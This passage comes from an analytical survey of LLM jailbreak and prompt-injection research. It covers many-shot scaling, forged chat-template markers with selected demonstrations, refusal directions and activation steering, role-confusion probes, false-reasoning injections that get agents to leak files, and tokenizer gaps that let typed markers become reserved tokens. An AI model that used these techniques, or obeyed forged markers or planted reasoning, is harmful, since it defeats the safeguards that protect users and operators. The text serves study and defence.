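where $W$ is the size of the window, $R$ is the space reserved for everything else, $d$ is the length of one demonstration, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that the system message, the template's markers, the real question and the reply need 1,200 tokens, and that each demonstration has 250. A window of 4,096 tokens leaves 2,896 for demonstrations, enough for 11. A window of 8,192 leaves 6,992, enough for 27.

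Allowing 250 tokens for a question with a fairly full answer is realistic. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts for harmful questions had nearly 70,000 tokens. If these were the prompts with 205 demonstrations, each demonstration averaged about 340 tokens.

On Claude 2.0, the success rates for 11 demonstrations should lie between those for 8 and 16, so they should be at most 6%. For 27 demonstrations, the highest plausible rate is about 18%, for deceptive content. To reach the rates for 205 demonstrations, an attacker would need a window of about 52,000 tokens. The power law is broadly consistent with this pattern. If $K$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, moving from 11 to 27 demonstrations reduces the model's remaining resistance, measured by the left side of the equation, by 36%. Moving from 27 to 205 removes 64% of what is left.

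These predictions assume that the attacker uses plain demonstrations of this length. Anything that lowers $C$ reduces the number needed. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, halving $C$ gives about 51 demonstrations the effect of 205. Anil and colleagues confirmed part of this when they added a second, simple jailbreak to every demonstration, which made harmful replies more likely at every prompt length. They also found that relabelling the speakers in the dialogue changed $C$ but had little effect on $\alpha$. A short window might therefore offer little protection against an attacker who improves the demonstrations instead of adding more.

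### Fewer demonstrations with template markers

Zheng and colleagues tested example-based attacks on small open models with context windows of 8,192 tokens or less. In their first trials, plain demonstrations had some success on models such as Qwen1.5-7B but almost none on Llama-2-7B.

They then added the target model's own template markers to the demonstrations, since the model can treat a typed marker as a real change of speaker. They also automatically searched a prepared pool for demonstrations that made the model more likely to begin complying. The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B, with Llama Guard as the judge.

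| Success rate (%) | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With markers | 0 | 26 | 38 |
| With markers and selection | 58 | 96 | 96 |

Each rate is based on 50 AdvBench requests. With four demonstrations, selection raised the number of successes from 13 to 48, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Without selection, increasing the demonstrations from four to eight raised the number of successes from 13 to 19. This is much weaker evidence of an effect, because the 95% intervals for the two rates, roughly 16% to 40% and 26% to 52%, overlap considerably.

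Success depended on the choice of markers. When Zheng and colleagues used markers from Qwen1.5's template on Llama-2, the success rate was 0%, even with selected demonstrations. A different marker from Llama-2's own template gave 6%. In the ChatInject experiments, by contrast, imitations of other models' templates were effective on GPT-4o and Grok-3, but those experiments tested prompt injection on much newer models.

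Because the demonstrations also came from AdvBench, the model might have copied an answer to a similar request. Zheng and colleagues checked this by removing demonstrations that resembled the request, and the success rate with eight selected demonstrations was still 94%. On requests from HarmBench, the rate was 92% with selected demonstrations but only 1% without selection. The 38% success rate for markers without selection may therefore apply only to AdvBench or very similar requests.

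Llama-3-8B needed more demonstrations than Llama-2-7B, and selection without markers was not enough on either model. With both markers and selection, the success rate on Llama-3-8B exceeded 90% within its 8,192-token window. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better safety training explains why it needed more demonstrations. On Qwen1.5 and two other open models with weaker resistance, either markers or selection alone was enough for success rates near 100%. These differences fit the idea that safety training raises the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, but even Llama-3's training didn't raise it beyond what fits in the model's window.

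The study's main results come only from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its 50 requests are too few to detect small differences. The selection method uses the model's output probabilities, which a company can withhold. It needed an average of 88 queries for each successful jailbreak on AdvBench, so an attack with few demonstrations may still require many attempts, which a company that monitors its service might notice.

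Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with one or two demonstrations and reached success rates of 84% and 86%. But their prompt also included forceful instructions about how to reply, and it succeeded 40% to 44% of the time even without markers or selection. The GPT-4 results therefore don't measure what the demonstrations contributed.

### Results on newer models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. The paper is mainly about a defence called SafeEnd, but they also measured how well the attacks work without it. They tested plain many-shot prompts and PANDAS, a later version that adds approving remarks to the dialogue and chooses demonstrations to suit the topic.

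| Success rate (%) | Many-shot, HarmBench | PANDAS, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | PANDAS, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 68.0 | 74.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.6 |

The two small open models were much more vulnerable than the two closed ones. It isn't clear how many demonstrations produced these rates. Chen and colleagues label them as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as Llama-3.1's rate with 64 and 39.5% as Qwen2.5's with 256. They report 22.0% for Qwen2.5 with 32. The table is therefore poor evidence about short contexts, even though 32 demonstrations of moderate length would fit in 8,192 tokens.

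Chen and colleagues also increased the number of demonstrations from 32 to 256 on four models. The success rate rose to 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Both are far below the rates for Claude 2.0 at 205 demonstrations, though the requests and the judge were different. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the models complied with the same requests without an attack, so some of the successes may be requests the models would have answered anyway, or mistakes by the judge.

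Within the Claude 2.0 family, Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from demonstrations, with a higher $\alpha$, and warned that this might make them more vulnerable. The later results for GPT-4o and Gemini don't follow that pattern, but they don't refute it, because these models had different safety training and stronger resistance at the start could outweigh faster learning.

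Models with low attack success rates for many-shot prompts can still be vulnerable to other attacks. X-Teaming, which uses other models to pursue a harmful goal over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 89.3% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and none of these tests combines template markers with selected demonstrations as Zheng and colleagues did. The results for Llama-2 and Llama-3 therefore remain the main evidence about that combination, and they may not apply to current models.

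### Number, length and content

An attacker with limited space has to choose between many short demonstrations and a few long ones. Zheng and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Llama-2-7B with short demonstrations of about 64 tokens. Without markers or selection, the success rate was 0% with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations and 92% with 64.

Such a sudden increase is compatible with the power law, as the $C = 40$ example illustrates. The probability of compliance may have risen steadily from the start, but from such a low level that it produced no successes in 50 requests until well after the 32nd demonstration.

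The length of the demonstrations also mattered. Eight short demonstrations with markers succeeded on 88% of the requests without any selection, while eight longer ones, with answers of up to 256 tokens, succeeded on only 30% in the comparable test. The difference of 29 requests out of 50 is too large to be chance, but the shortened demonstrations may also have differed in content. The result at least shows that an attacker doesn't necessarily lose anything by shortening the demonstrations.

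The content of the demonstrations had an equally large effect. Selection alone raised the success rate with four demonstrations from 26% to 96%, without changing their typical length. On newer models, the gains from PANDAS were usually small. They ranged from less than one point on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 21 points on Llama-3.1 with AdvBench requests. Choosing better demonstrations may therefore matter less on more resistant models, although PANDAS and the method of Zheng and colleagues choose them differently.

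Variety can compensate for a lack of relevant examples. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after showing it demonstrations from other categories. Demonstrations of discrimination alone did not work, but a mixture of all the other categories worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. For most other target categories, a mixture without the target was somewhat less effective, though success still rose with the number of demonstrations. In the grass example, a transcript in which the assistant breaks many rules, rather than just one unrelated rule, suggests that it doesn't follow rules at all.

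*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a mathematical account of these effects for models that handle images as well as text. It treats each harmful demonstration as evidence that the next reply will also be harmful. This evidence has to overcome the bias toward safe replies that training produces. More or stronger demonstrations add evidence, while harmless exchanges count against it. Similar demonstrations add less because they are partly redundant. This agrees with the results on variety and suggests why the benefit of each new demonstration might shrink as the prompt grows, as the power law requires.

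The theory doesn't establish which factor matters most in practice, and none of these experiments varied number, length and content together. For Llama-2-7B, content seems to matter more than number, because four well-chosen demonstrations with markers did slightly better than 64 plain ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that the success rate was highest at 64 demonstrations and didn't improve with 256.

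### Does a short window protect?

The results for Llama-2-7B show that a 4,096-token window is not a reliable defence. The earlier calculation allowed only 11 demonstrations in that space because it assumed 250 tokens for each. Zheng and colleagues fitted in 64 by using shorter ones, which must have averaged a little under 64 tokens each. These demonstrations, used without markers or selection, succeeded on 92% of the requests.

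The attack takes even less space with markers and selection. The answers in the longer demonstrations had at most 256 tokens, so four demonstrations with their questions need little more than 1,000 tokens. A context window small enough to exclude them would be too small for most ordinary uses, such as summarising a long article.

Chen and colleagues report newer figures on prompt length, with averages of 1,647 to 5,330 tokens across eight models, including the short demonstration that their defence adds. All eight averages are below 8,192 tokens, and six are below 4,096. It's unclear whether this means that modern attacks fit easily into short windows, because Chen and colleagues don't specify which attack the prompts contained or how many demonstrations they had. The averages could describe multi-turn conversations, which the study also tested. They almost certainly don't describe prompts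 with 256 demonstrations, because the demonstrations would have to average about 21 tokens each to fit in even the longest average prompt, which is very short when the answers are lists of instructions.

These lengths are also hard to link to success rates. Six of the eight models, including two versions of Claude and three of Llama-3, don't appear in the study's attack tests. The other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had average prompts of 2,649 and 4,357 tokens, but many-shot attacks on them succeeded only about 10% to 12% of the time. Some attack prompts are short enough for a small context window, but their length isn't evidence that a short many-shot prompt succeeds on a recent model.

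Most current models have much larger context windows. If 1,200 tokens are reserved and each demonstration takes 250, as before, the 32,768-token sequences used to train Qwen3 have room for 126 demonstrations, and the extended window of 131,072 tokens has room for 519. A company could still limit the length of a user's message without changing the model. That would stop attacks that depend on hundreds of long demonstrations, but the results for Llama-2 and Llama-3 suggest that it would not stop an attacker who can make an attack work with only a few.

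## Explanations and the tests made inside models

An attack's success rate measures how often a model answers when it should refuse, but different causes could produce the same rate. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the attacks described so far. To test them, some teams have recorded the numbers inside open models during an attack, and others have changed those numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

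### Four explanations

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two of the four explanations in *Jailbroken*. One, which they call mismatched generalisation, is that a model sees far more kinds of text in pre-training than in safety training, so it learns to understand forms of request that it has never learned to refuse. Their main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a random-looking string of letters and digits. Large models probably learn it during pre-training, while safety training is unlikely to include anything so unnatural. On this explanation, the same is true of requests written as programs, which the model can understand but its safety training doesn't cover.

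Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other two aims. Suppose a user asks the model that must never name green what colour grass is, and tells it to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model writes the phrase, because training has discouraged it from refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then be an odd continuation, because text that begins this way rarely goes on to refuse. Another version of the attack forbids the words that refusals usually contain.

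Tests with small changes to these prompts support the explanation. When Wei and colleagues replaced the cheerful opening with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. When they reversed the rules about wording so that the prompt encouraged apologies, it gave no harmful answer to any request in the test set. The attacks therefore depended on what the extra instructions asked for, not just on their presence. Attacks built on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, but this is weaker evidence because an attack can work for reasons its designers didn't have in mind.

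Another explanation, associated with Qi and colleagues, is that refusal depends heavily on the first words of the reply. A reply that opens with a refusal will usually continue as one, but little remains to stop the model once it has begun to answer. This explanation overlaps with competing objectives, since the cheerful phrase works partly in this way. It also covers cases without competing instructions, such as the ChatBug experiments in which the attacker supplied the first words directly. Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack was much stronger when they asked for the reply in Base64 too, which suggests that the words a model has already written affect whether it refuses.

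The remaining explanation is that models infer who is speaking from cues that anyone can imitate, such as writing style or text that resembles a marker. Part of a user's message could then pass for the model's own reasoning.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | An unusual form of request works without any added instructions | Safety training on that form makes no difference |
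| Competing objectives | The added instructions work even when the request is in plain English | Removing the instructions makes no difference |
| First words of the reply | Changing only the opening changes the outcome | Models often go back to refusing after an agreeable opening |
| Unreliable cues to the speaker | False cues cause mistakes even in harmless text | Models follow the real markers when style points elsewhere |

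More than one explanation can apply to a single attack. In the CodeMimicry tests on GPT-4o, removing an instruction not to refuse eliminated most of the attack's success, which fits competing objectives. The program alone still worked on about a third of the requests, which fits mismatched generalisation. Example-based attacks also look like a competition between the pattern in the prompt and the training to refuse, and the power law describes how the balance shifts as examples are added. Unreliable cues can't explain most code-form requests, because the user did write them.

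Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not by itself solve either of the problems they described. A conflict between training goals remains at any model size, and extra ability can widen the range of requests that safety training does not cover. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### A refusal direction for code

For each token, a model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions. If the states for refused requests lie mostly to one side of the states for answered requests, the direction from one group's average to the other's may be related to refusal.

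Liang and colleagues looked for such a direction in Llama-3-8B. They collected 50 CodeMimicry prompts that had succeeded on the model, 50 that it had refused, and 50 harmless programs generated with DeepSeek-R1. They recorded the model's state at the last token of each prompt, because the model computes the first word of its reply from that state.

They then drew the states as points on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together. In the earlier layers the three groups overlapped. From layer 16, about halfway through the model, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful prompts stayed close to the harmless programs. Distances on such a map can mislead, so Liang and colleagues also calculated a refusal direction for each layer:

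$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average state, and the division gives $v$ a length of 1. A group's projection score is $\mu \cdot v$, which measures how far its average lies along $v$.

This made-up example uses two numbers in place of thousands. If the refused prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless programs average (1, −1), the difference is (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). On average, the refused prompts score 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 5.2, and the harmless programs score 0.2.

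The scores for Llama-3-8B followed this pattern, with the refused prompts increasingly positive in later layers and the harmless programs negative. The definition of the direction guarantees that the refused group scores higher, by a gap equal to the distance between the averages (5 in the example). The only real finding is that the successful prompts, which were not used to calculate $v$, scored close to the harmless programs in every layer examined.

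Two groups can have similar scores but different states. In the example, a successful group that averaged (4, −5) would also score 0.2, although it is far from the harmless average of (1, −1). The maps suggest that this didn't happen in Llama-3-8B, at least not to an extreme degree.

Liang and colleagues conclude that CodeMimicry succeeds by keeping the model's state outside the region that safety training has linked to refusal. This is probably true, but it is close to restating that the attack worked. They sorted the prompts by outcome, and the state at the last token determines how the reply begins, so that state must differ between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. They would have found the same scores whether the model failed to detect the harm in the successful prompts (mismatched generalisation) or detected it but the instructions outweighed it (competing objectives).

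A better test would derive a direction for harmfulness from plain requests, separately from whether the model refuses them, and then apply it to the successful programs. A high score would suggest that the model represented the request as harmful and answered anyway. Matching the refused and successful prompts by topic would also help, because if the refused prompts asked for more obviously dangerous things, the refusal direction may partly reflect the subject of the request.

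### Steering the model

A projection only shows that a state and an outcome occur together. To test whether the state affects the outcome, Liang and colleagues changed it while the model was running, a method known as activation steering:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v'$$

where $h$ is the original state, $\alpha$ is the strength of the push and $v'$ is a direction calculated from the refused and successful prompts. As they increased $\alpha$, the model refused more of the prompts that had previously succeeded, and the effect was stronger near layer 16. The prompts that it had previously refused gave nearly the reverse result, and the steered model completed programs with harmful content.

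The paper's text describes $v'$ as pointing from the refused prompts to the successful ones, but its formula gives the opposite direction. Refusals rise with a stronger push along $v'$, which agrees with the formula, so the error seems to be in the description. It doesn't affect the main result that moving the state along this line changes how often the model refuses.

Steering is stronger evidence than the projections because it is an intervention. It shows that the direction can influence refusal in Llama-3-8B, but not why an unmodified CodeMimicry prompt leaves the model in a state where it doesn't refuse. A comparison with random directions of the same length would be useful, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output.

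Liang and colleagues repeated the projection on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, with 27 refused prompts, 50 successful ones and the same 50 harmless programs. They found the same pattern, and the separation was greatest in the final layers. The result is not limited to one small model, but both models are Llamas, and the closed models in the CodeMimicry comparison could work differently.

### Replacing the vector of a marker

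On Llama-3.1-8B, a forged marker encoded as one reserved token was far more effective than the same characters encoded as several ordinary tokens. A token's number only selects a row from a table. That row, a list of numbers called the token's input vector, enters the model's first layer. To test whether this vector caused the difference, Zhan and colleagues left the whole sequence in place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers.

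They tried three replacements. The first was the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces, which carries some of the information in the spelling but occupies a single position. The second was the vector of the ordinary token closest to the marker's own vector. The third was the vector of a different reserved token, which marks the end of a text in Qwen3 and a call to a built-in tool in Llama-3.1. The table gives attack success rates for the 510 direct-harm cases in InjecAgent.

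| Success rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved marker, unchanged | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Marker split into ordinary tokens | 39.8 | 78.2 |
| Average of the ordinary pieces | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Nearest ordinary token | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| A different reserved token | 96.1 | 86.9 |

On Llama-3.1, a single vector accounts for most of the difference. All three replacement tests used the same sequence length and surrounding text, yet the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with one substitute and 58.4% with another. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers lowered the success rate by only about six points, so there was much less of a difference to explain. The two ordinary substitutes did no better than the split markers, and the reserved one did as well as the original.

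Zhan and colleagues interpret the vector as a learned signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. The success of the different reserved tokens slightly complicates this interpretation, since neither normally opens a user or system turn. The model may instead have learned something more general, for example that a reserved vector belongs to the template and that the text around it should be read as structure. It would then identify the speaker from the role name that follows the marker.

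The result for the nearest ordinary token is harder to interpret. Llama-3.1 may respond to any vector sufficiently like a reserved one, but even the nearest ordinary token may not be very similar to the marker. On Qwen3-8B, the closest ordinary token has a cosine similarity of only 0.070 to the marker, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Vectors from randomly chosen ordinary tokens would make a good comparison. If some of them also restored the attack on Llama-3.1, similarity to the marker would not be the reason.

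In a related test, Zhan and colleagues split the marker's characters into ordinary tokens in different ways, some with an average vector closer to the reserved token's than others. On three models, using the reserved token instead of the closest split raised the success rate by 18 to 47 points. Using a closer split instead of a more distant one raised it by at most 17 points, and not at all on Llama-3.1. Ordinary tokens therefore can't fully replace the reserved one, even when their average vector is relatively close to it.

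These tests are unusually direct because they change one part of the input and observe what the agent does. They test prompt injection, however, and provide little evidence about refusal. They also complicate the explanation that models rely on unreliable cues. On Llama-3.1, developers want the model to trust the reserved marker, and the failure is in software that lets an attacker produce it. The explanation fits Qwen3-8B better because that model responds strongly to the marker's spelling.

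### What instruction tuning changes

If reserved markers gain their authority from training on conversations, a base model should have little or no preference for them. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to act as assistants. Base models don't reliably end a turn, so the researchers could not count completed tool calls. Instead, they gave both versions the same prompts and the beginning of a tool call, then compared the scores each model gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool as the next word.

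These scores are logits, the raw numbers from which a model calculates probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The table shows how much the reserved markers raised the logit of the attacker's tool relative to that of the user's tool, compared with split markers and the same number of tokens, over 200 cases.

| Advantage from reserved markers (logits) | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
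|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning moved all three models toward the reserved marker, and none of the base models preferred it. For the tuned Qwen3-8B, an advantage of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's, and for Qwen3-1.7B, an advantage of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. The effect of adding extra tokens did not differ significantly between the base and tuned versions of any model, so the models had not simply become more sensitive to unusual tokenization.

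The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest advantage of the tuned models, but in the agent tests splitting its markers reduced the attack's success on direct harm by almost 59 points. This may be because the test began every tool call in Qwen's format, which Seed-OSS doesn't normally use. The comparison also treats fine-tuning as a single step, so it can't show whether training on ordinary conversation, on tool use or against prompt injection gave the markers their authority.

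### Measuring which speaker a model perceives

In their "Who Said What" test, Edelman and colleagues asked models who had written a passage. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to read the answer from the model's internal states instead. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate the probability of each label from the hidden state at one token. The labels were the four usual roles and a fifth for the model's own reasoning.

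A probe trained on real conversations could learn style instead of role, because text inside user markers usually sounds like a user. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage inside each of the five roles' markers in turn, producing 1,250 sequences. The wording was the same in all five versions, so the probe could only learn the difference the markers made. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the speakers in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

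Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a gpt-oss-20b conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, tokens in the model's reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85%, while the user's and assistant's words scored 3% and 5%. When they removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

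They then tested four models on user-written text from 200 conversations, placing it first inside user markers and then inside tool markers, as in a prompt injection.

| Average score for text in a user's style (%) | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
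| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If the models represented speakers according to the markers, the middle column would be close to zero. The markers had some effect, since every model's user score fell, but style had a much larger effect. This supports the explanation that models use unreliable cues, and the test used no harmful requests that a model might refuse.

### From role confusion to attack success

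Ye and colleagues tested whether this confusion matters in an attack by having a second model write false reasoning, in the target model's style, concluding that a harmful request was acceptable. In the colour example, the user's message would include a passage written like the model's own reasoning, concluding that the model could say "green" because the user had a lucky coin. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models that complied with at most 4% of the plain requests.

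The quality of the argument hardly mattered, as absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when Ye and colleagues had the false reasoning rewritten as ordinary prose that made the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have treated the original passage as their own conclusion, rather than being persuaded by it.

The probe results were consistent with this. In gpt-oss-20b, the false reasoning had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. The rewritten versions scored 29%. Ye and colleagues also sorted 626 attempts, half in each style, by their reasoning score. The attack succeeded in 9% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. They calculated these scores from the prompt, before the model began its reply.

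Some of this relationship may reflect the difference between the two styles. Rewriting lowers both the score and the success rate, so mixing the two versions would produce a correlation even if the score were unrelated to success within either one. It is hard to judge how much of the relationship the style difference doesn't explain, because the paper gives two success rates for the original style on gpt-oss-20b, 61% in one table and over 80% in the main experiment. If the higher figure is right, the style difference alone could account for most of the rise.

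Partial rewrites provide some evidence that the relationship is gradual. Changing only the clipped sentence structure lowered the reasoning score from 79% to 42% and the success rate from 61% to 26%. Changing only the pronouns lowered them to 75% and 58%. Replacing a few characteristic phrases lowered both by amounts between these two.

The experiment on agents is better controlled. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages with 212 different introductions, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. They measured the user score of the command alone, so the words being scored never changed. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the attacker a private file 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. Introductions that named the user made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by user score. Even among these introductions, a higher score predicted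 more successful attacks.

That is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to prompt injection, but it doesn't prove that the measured state causes the agent to obey. The introductions could affect the score and the behaviour separately. A direct test would change the state without changing the text, as Liang and colleagues did when they steered Llama-3-8B, and then check whether the agent became more or less obedient.

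What the score represents is also uncertain. In real conversations, reasoning markers and reasoning-like prose both make further reasoning likely. A probe might therefore detect the model's prediction of what kind of text comes next rather than its representation of who wrote the text. Ye and colleagues argue that the link with attack success supports their interpretation. Edelman and colleagues, who trained similar probes on whole artificial conversations, call probes trained on single messages an inconsistent tool for interpreting models.

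A model may also mistake the speaker and still not obey. In another of Ye and colleagues' agent tests, ordinary injections that posed as the user succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would explain why false reasoning, a newer attack, succeeded in 56% to 70% of runs. This is plausible, but the probes can't confirm it because they don't measure whether models recognise attacks.

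### Style against markers

Ye and colleagues found that style mostly overrides the markers, while Zhan and colleagues found that one marker's vector could raise an attack's success rate from about 40% to 98%. Part of this difference comes from the models they studied. Only the Qwen3 family was both tested by Zhan and colleagues and probed by Ye and colleagues, and its models responded strongly to text in both studies. Zhan and colleagues found their largest effects in Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, which Ye and colleagues didn't probe.

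The studies also placed the markers differently. Ye and colleagues put one set of markers around an entire conversation, so most of the text was far from them, while Zhan and colleagues put forged markers right next to the attacker's instruction. A model might respond strongly to a marker at first and rely more on style as the message continues. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that in system messages, the system score fell as the text went on, and adding more system markers did not restore it.

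Neither study followed a model through training to see when it came to rely on one kind of cue or the other.

### A two-layer model

Edelman and colleagues did this with a model small enough to train from scratch. In principle, a transformer (the usual design for language models) needs only two layers to find the latest reserved marker and read the role name after it. But if style always matches the markers in the training data, a model that relies on style will do equally well on that data, so training won't correct it.

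The artificial conversations contained user, assistant and tool messages in random order. The messages were meaningless strings of random tokens, but token frequencies differed between speakers, giving each a recognisable "style". The assistant had two styles, one for replying to a user and one for replying to a tool, so the model had to identify the previous speaker to predict the assistant's next token correctly.

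Training had three stages, meant to resemble those of a real model. In pre-training, 90% of the conversations had no separators, and the other 10% had separators made of ordinary tokens. In instruction tuning, all the conversations had reserved markers. The last stage added tool messages written in the user's style and trained the model to respond to them as tool messages. It also included user messages written in the style of a tool.

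Edelman and colleagues tested the model with misleading style, forged markers made of ordinary tokens, and both together. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the right style of reply than to any alternative.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After training against misleading style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Misleading style | Fooled | Mostly correct |
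| Forged markers | Correct | Fooled |
| Both together | Fooled | Still fooled, slightly less often |

After instruction tuning, the model looked resistant to forged markers, but only because it paid little attention to structure of any kind. Its attention pattern, which shows how much it draws on each earlier token, was concentrated on the words of nearby messages. The last stage of training moved that attention to the most recent role name that appeared to begin a message. This solved the problem of misleading style but made the model more vulnerable to forged markers, because it had not learned to distinguish reserved markers from imitations.

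The experiment supports the explanation that models infer who is speaking from unreliable cues, and it adds a reason the cues differ between models. Companies that train heavily against misleading content could end up with models that rely on anything resembling a marker. This reliance could also explain why a model does well on tests of familiar injections but fails when an attacker imitates the chat template.

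The experiment shows only what can happen. The model has two layers, and its messages are random tokens with no instructions to obey or refuse. The designers also made confusion possible by using ordinary tokens as separators in a tenth of the pre-training data. This is a reasonable imitation of the internet, which contains many transcripts and formatted chats, but the result might depend on the proportion of such data.

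To see whether the same thing happens in a real language model, Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on the "Who Said What" task, one against misleading content and the other against forged markers. They kept some examples of both kinds for testing. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. The copy trained against forged markers did not improve on misleading content. The copy trained against misleading content improved slightly on a few styles of forged marker, reaching 36.2% accuracy at best, but not on imitations of Qwen's own template.

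This confirms that protection against one kind of cue doesn't necessarily extend to the other. It can't confirm that reliance shifts from style to structure, because Qwen3.5-27B was already completely fooled by both before the fine-tuning. Testing for that shift would require a model that starts out resistant to forged markers.

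## Audits of tokenizers, templating software and code interpreters

The ordinary software around a model largely determines whether a forged marker becomes a reserved token and whether a harmful program does any damage. Several researchers have inspected this software, sometimes without running a model. Such audits can show that a weakness exists and how many systems share it, but finding out how often attackers exploit it would take records of real incidents.

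### What the tokenizer option misses

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes typed markers as ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues checked its coverage in the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. These models use only 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, covering 255 models, the option leaves at least one tool-related marker as a reserved token.

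The cause is a label in the tokenizer's configuration. Developers can add entries, called added tokens, to the ordinary vocabulary, and they label each one as special or not. The tokenizer first searches a text for added tokens of both kinds and replaces each match with its single number, then splits the rest into ordinary pieces. The protective option turns off that search only for tokens labeled special. Developers nearly always label the markers that open and close a message as special, but often don't do so for the markers around tool calls and results. This is probably because software commonly deletes special tokens from a model's reply, and the program that carries out tool calls has to find the tool-call markers there.

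In Qwen3, for example, the option splits a typed copy of the marker around a user message into several ordinary tokens, but a typed copy of an inner tag around a tool's result still becomes one reserved token. Text from a web page can therefore appear to end the tool result that contains it.

| Models | Tool-related markers the option misses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
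| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

These counts include the markers around a model's reasoning, so some of the 33 configurations may expose only those. But the census probably undercounts by excluding markers that the template would have inserted anyway, since an attacker could still add an extra copy.

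The missed markers help an attacker, but less than role markers do. When Zhan and colleagues built an injection only from missed tool markers, the reserved encoding raised attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points, compared with 39 to 66 for role markers on three of the four model families.

The census measures what the option would cover if developers turned it on, but most apparently don't. *Token Injection*, a talk by Ding and Xu at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, estimated that about 0% of open models use this built-in protection. It added that inference servers, the programs that run models for users, fail to start when the protection is on. The estimate is rough but fits Qwen's decision to abandon its safe default. Without the option, typed role markers can become reserved tokens too, so actual exposure is probably wider than the census figure. But the census counts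 popular downloads, not working agents, and outsiders can't insert markers into an agent that never reads text from strangers.

### Escaping designed for web pages

Many developers also write their own prompt template, separate from the model's chat template, which has fixed text and slots for data such as a customer's email. Handlebars is a widely used program for filling these slots. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether Handlebars' default setting keeps forged markers out of a prompt.

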